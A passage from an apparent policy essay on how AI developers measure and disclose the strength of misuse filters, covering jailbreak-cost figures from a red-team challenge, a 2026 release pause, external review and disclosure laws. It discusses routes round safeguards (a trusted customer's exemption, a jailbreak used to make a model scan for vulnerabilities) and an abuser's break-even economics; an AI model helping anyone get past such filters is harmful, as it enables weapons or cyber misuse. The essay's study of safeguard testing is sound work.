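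These people did not have to defeat the filters. An abuser among them would only have needed to get hired, so the 50 hours were irrelevant. There may have been no such abuser, but a person who wants to misuse a model will look for the easiest way in, so a safety case has to cover every route by which people can reach the model. In May 2025 Anthropic had considered whether an abuser might exploit a trusted customer's exemption, and judged it unlikely because of its vetting and monitoring.

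The August report also raised Anthropic's estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low". This estimate concerns the AI's own behaviour and not misuse, but it illustrates a problem with verbal scales, since readers can't tell whether the risk rose by a tenth or tenfold.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for the public model. Anthropic's draft scale has five levels, from "none" to "critical", so testers may have found jailbreaks at the three levels in between. Anthropic judged that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon, and it kept the biology safeguards from Fable 5.

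The card also describes a decision consistent with comparing cost and gain. Fable 5.1 lets every user search source code for vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had needed a jailbreak to make Fable 5 do this, though weaker models could find the same flaws. At the same time, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for other cyber requests because the new model was more capable, and accepted that the filters would block some harmless requests.

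### The release pause of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) said the public model had "strong" cybersecurity and biology safeguards, which allowed the company to offer it to everyone. Three weeks later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse filters. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as writing, "We found they were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) also reported the pause.

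The release pause is separate from a training delay announced on the same day. Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The end of the release pause depends on the filters getting better.

In the quoted passage, Amodei gives no measurable bar for that condition, so an outsider can't tell how far the filters fell short or what result would let Anthropic resume. One such bar might be that ten specialists, each working for 200 hours, fail to find a universal jailbreak, while the filters refuse no more than one harmless request in 1,000. These numbers are invented, but anyone could check a company's results against a rule like this.

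Still, the pause is evidence that Anthropic has some threshold, and that missing it can delay a product the company wants to sell. The reasoning also makes sense. A more capable model is worth more to an abuser, so filters that were good enough for Fable 5.2 may be too weak for its successor even if they are just as hard to defeat. Suppose a jailbreak costs $20,000 to find. An abuser who gains $15,000 from it on today's model loses $5,000, but if the next model doubles his gain, he makes a profit of $10,000.

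Amodei wants governments to apply a similar rule to all developers. One of his proposals would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". A regulator would have to decide what counts as a corresponding improvement and, for filters, choose a unit for measuring it.

### What other companies' figures measure

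Developers of other safeguards also publish figures, but in units that can't be converted into one another. OpenAI reports how many GPU hours it used to search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and Google reports how often SynthID watermarks can still be detected after ordinary edits.

Meta's estimate of the number of glasses that owners have tampered with comes closest to measuring the break-even condition, because an owner who leaves the light alone may have decided that defeating it isn't worth the trouble. But most owners never had a reason to defeat it, and none of the three figures shows what an abuser would have to spend.

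### What the law asks developers to publish

California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks, apply safeguards and review whether those safeguards are adequate before release. Developers may leave out details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. They can describe their approach in words rather than numbers, as Anthropic did with the phrase "significant obstacles". New York's RAISE Act will also require published safety frameworks starting in January 2027.

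The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI relies more on confidential reporting. Developers that sign it send detailed reports on their riskiest models to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries where needed to assess or reduce the risk. The AI Office may therefore see figures that are not published.

### Should developers publish the numbers?

Developers have reason to keep some details secret, because a list of the threats they fear most could give people ideas for misuse. Anthropic withheld the specific threats it had studied "to avoid inadvertently increasing the likelihood of attempted misuse", and it removed information that could help attackers from the public safeguards report.

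A cost figure carries much less of this danger. Anthropic published the 50 hours and the $26,000 without revealing how anyone got past the filters. A low figure could still attract abusers to a chatbot, but FAR.AI already publishes a ranking that abusers as well as customers can use to choose one. A developer could also repair a weakness before publishing the old figure.

A company could also show the full figures to an outsider. For the sabotage report, Anthropic gave METR a longer version without the public redactions and let it request more information. METR published its own review, which disputed some details but agreed that the risk was very low, Bowman said. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has rules for redactions and external review. In November, the company gave METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture "employee-like access" to its models,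 according to CyberScoop. Reviewers with that access could check a private threshold. The public would then have to trust the reviewers, which is easier if the company can't choose or dismiss them.

The harder objection is that the numbers would look more precise than they are. Anthropic says the risk that AI helps someone carry out an attack with such weapons "cannot be quantified in a way that is grounded in solid real-world statistics". This is a fair description of the number of attempts and the damage per attack. The cyber risk estimates described in the previous section differed more than tenfold depending on who supplied the inputs, so a company that announced an expected loss of $21 million a year on that basis would be misleading people.

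The objection doesn't apply to every input in the calculation. A developer can count the hours a red team spends and run trials to measure how much a jailbreak helps a novice. It can also estimate, as in the uplift model, the share of the added risk that its safeguards remove. For the inputs that are guesses, it could publish a range and calculate the result at both ends. If a safeguard passes at one end and fails at the other, readers learn which guess matters most.

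Feakins and colleagues give reasons both for and against setting a fixed threshold. Setting an acceptable level of risk is an ordinary part of safety engineering, so a developer that borrows the idea of a safety case should expect to name one. But they also object to turning the arguments in safety cases into rigid standards, because a safety case should change with the system and its surroundings. A threshold of 200 hours could be too strict for one product and too lenient for another, or could be out of date within a year if someone automates the search.

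Developers also have a commercial reason to withhold figures, though they are less likely to mention it. A company gains from publishing a good result but has reason to describe a bad one in words rather than numbers, so voluntary figures will tend to make safeguards look stronger than they are. Anthropic's founding strategy assumes that openness can counter this. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that sharing detailed analyses of risks with the public would improve society's oversight, and that competitors tend to copy a responsible practice once it helps a company recruit.

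At a minimum, a developer reporting on a test of a refusal layer should state which version of the filters people attacked and when, how many people took part, how many hours they spent in total, including those who failed, and how many succeeded. Anthropic published nearly all of this for its 2025 challenge, so readers can calculate that participants spent 925 hours per success when everyone's time is counted, compared with 50 hours per successful person when only the successful participants' time is counted.
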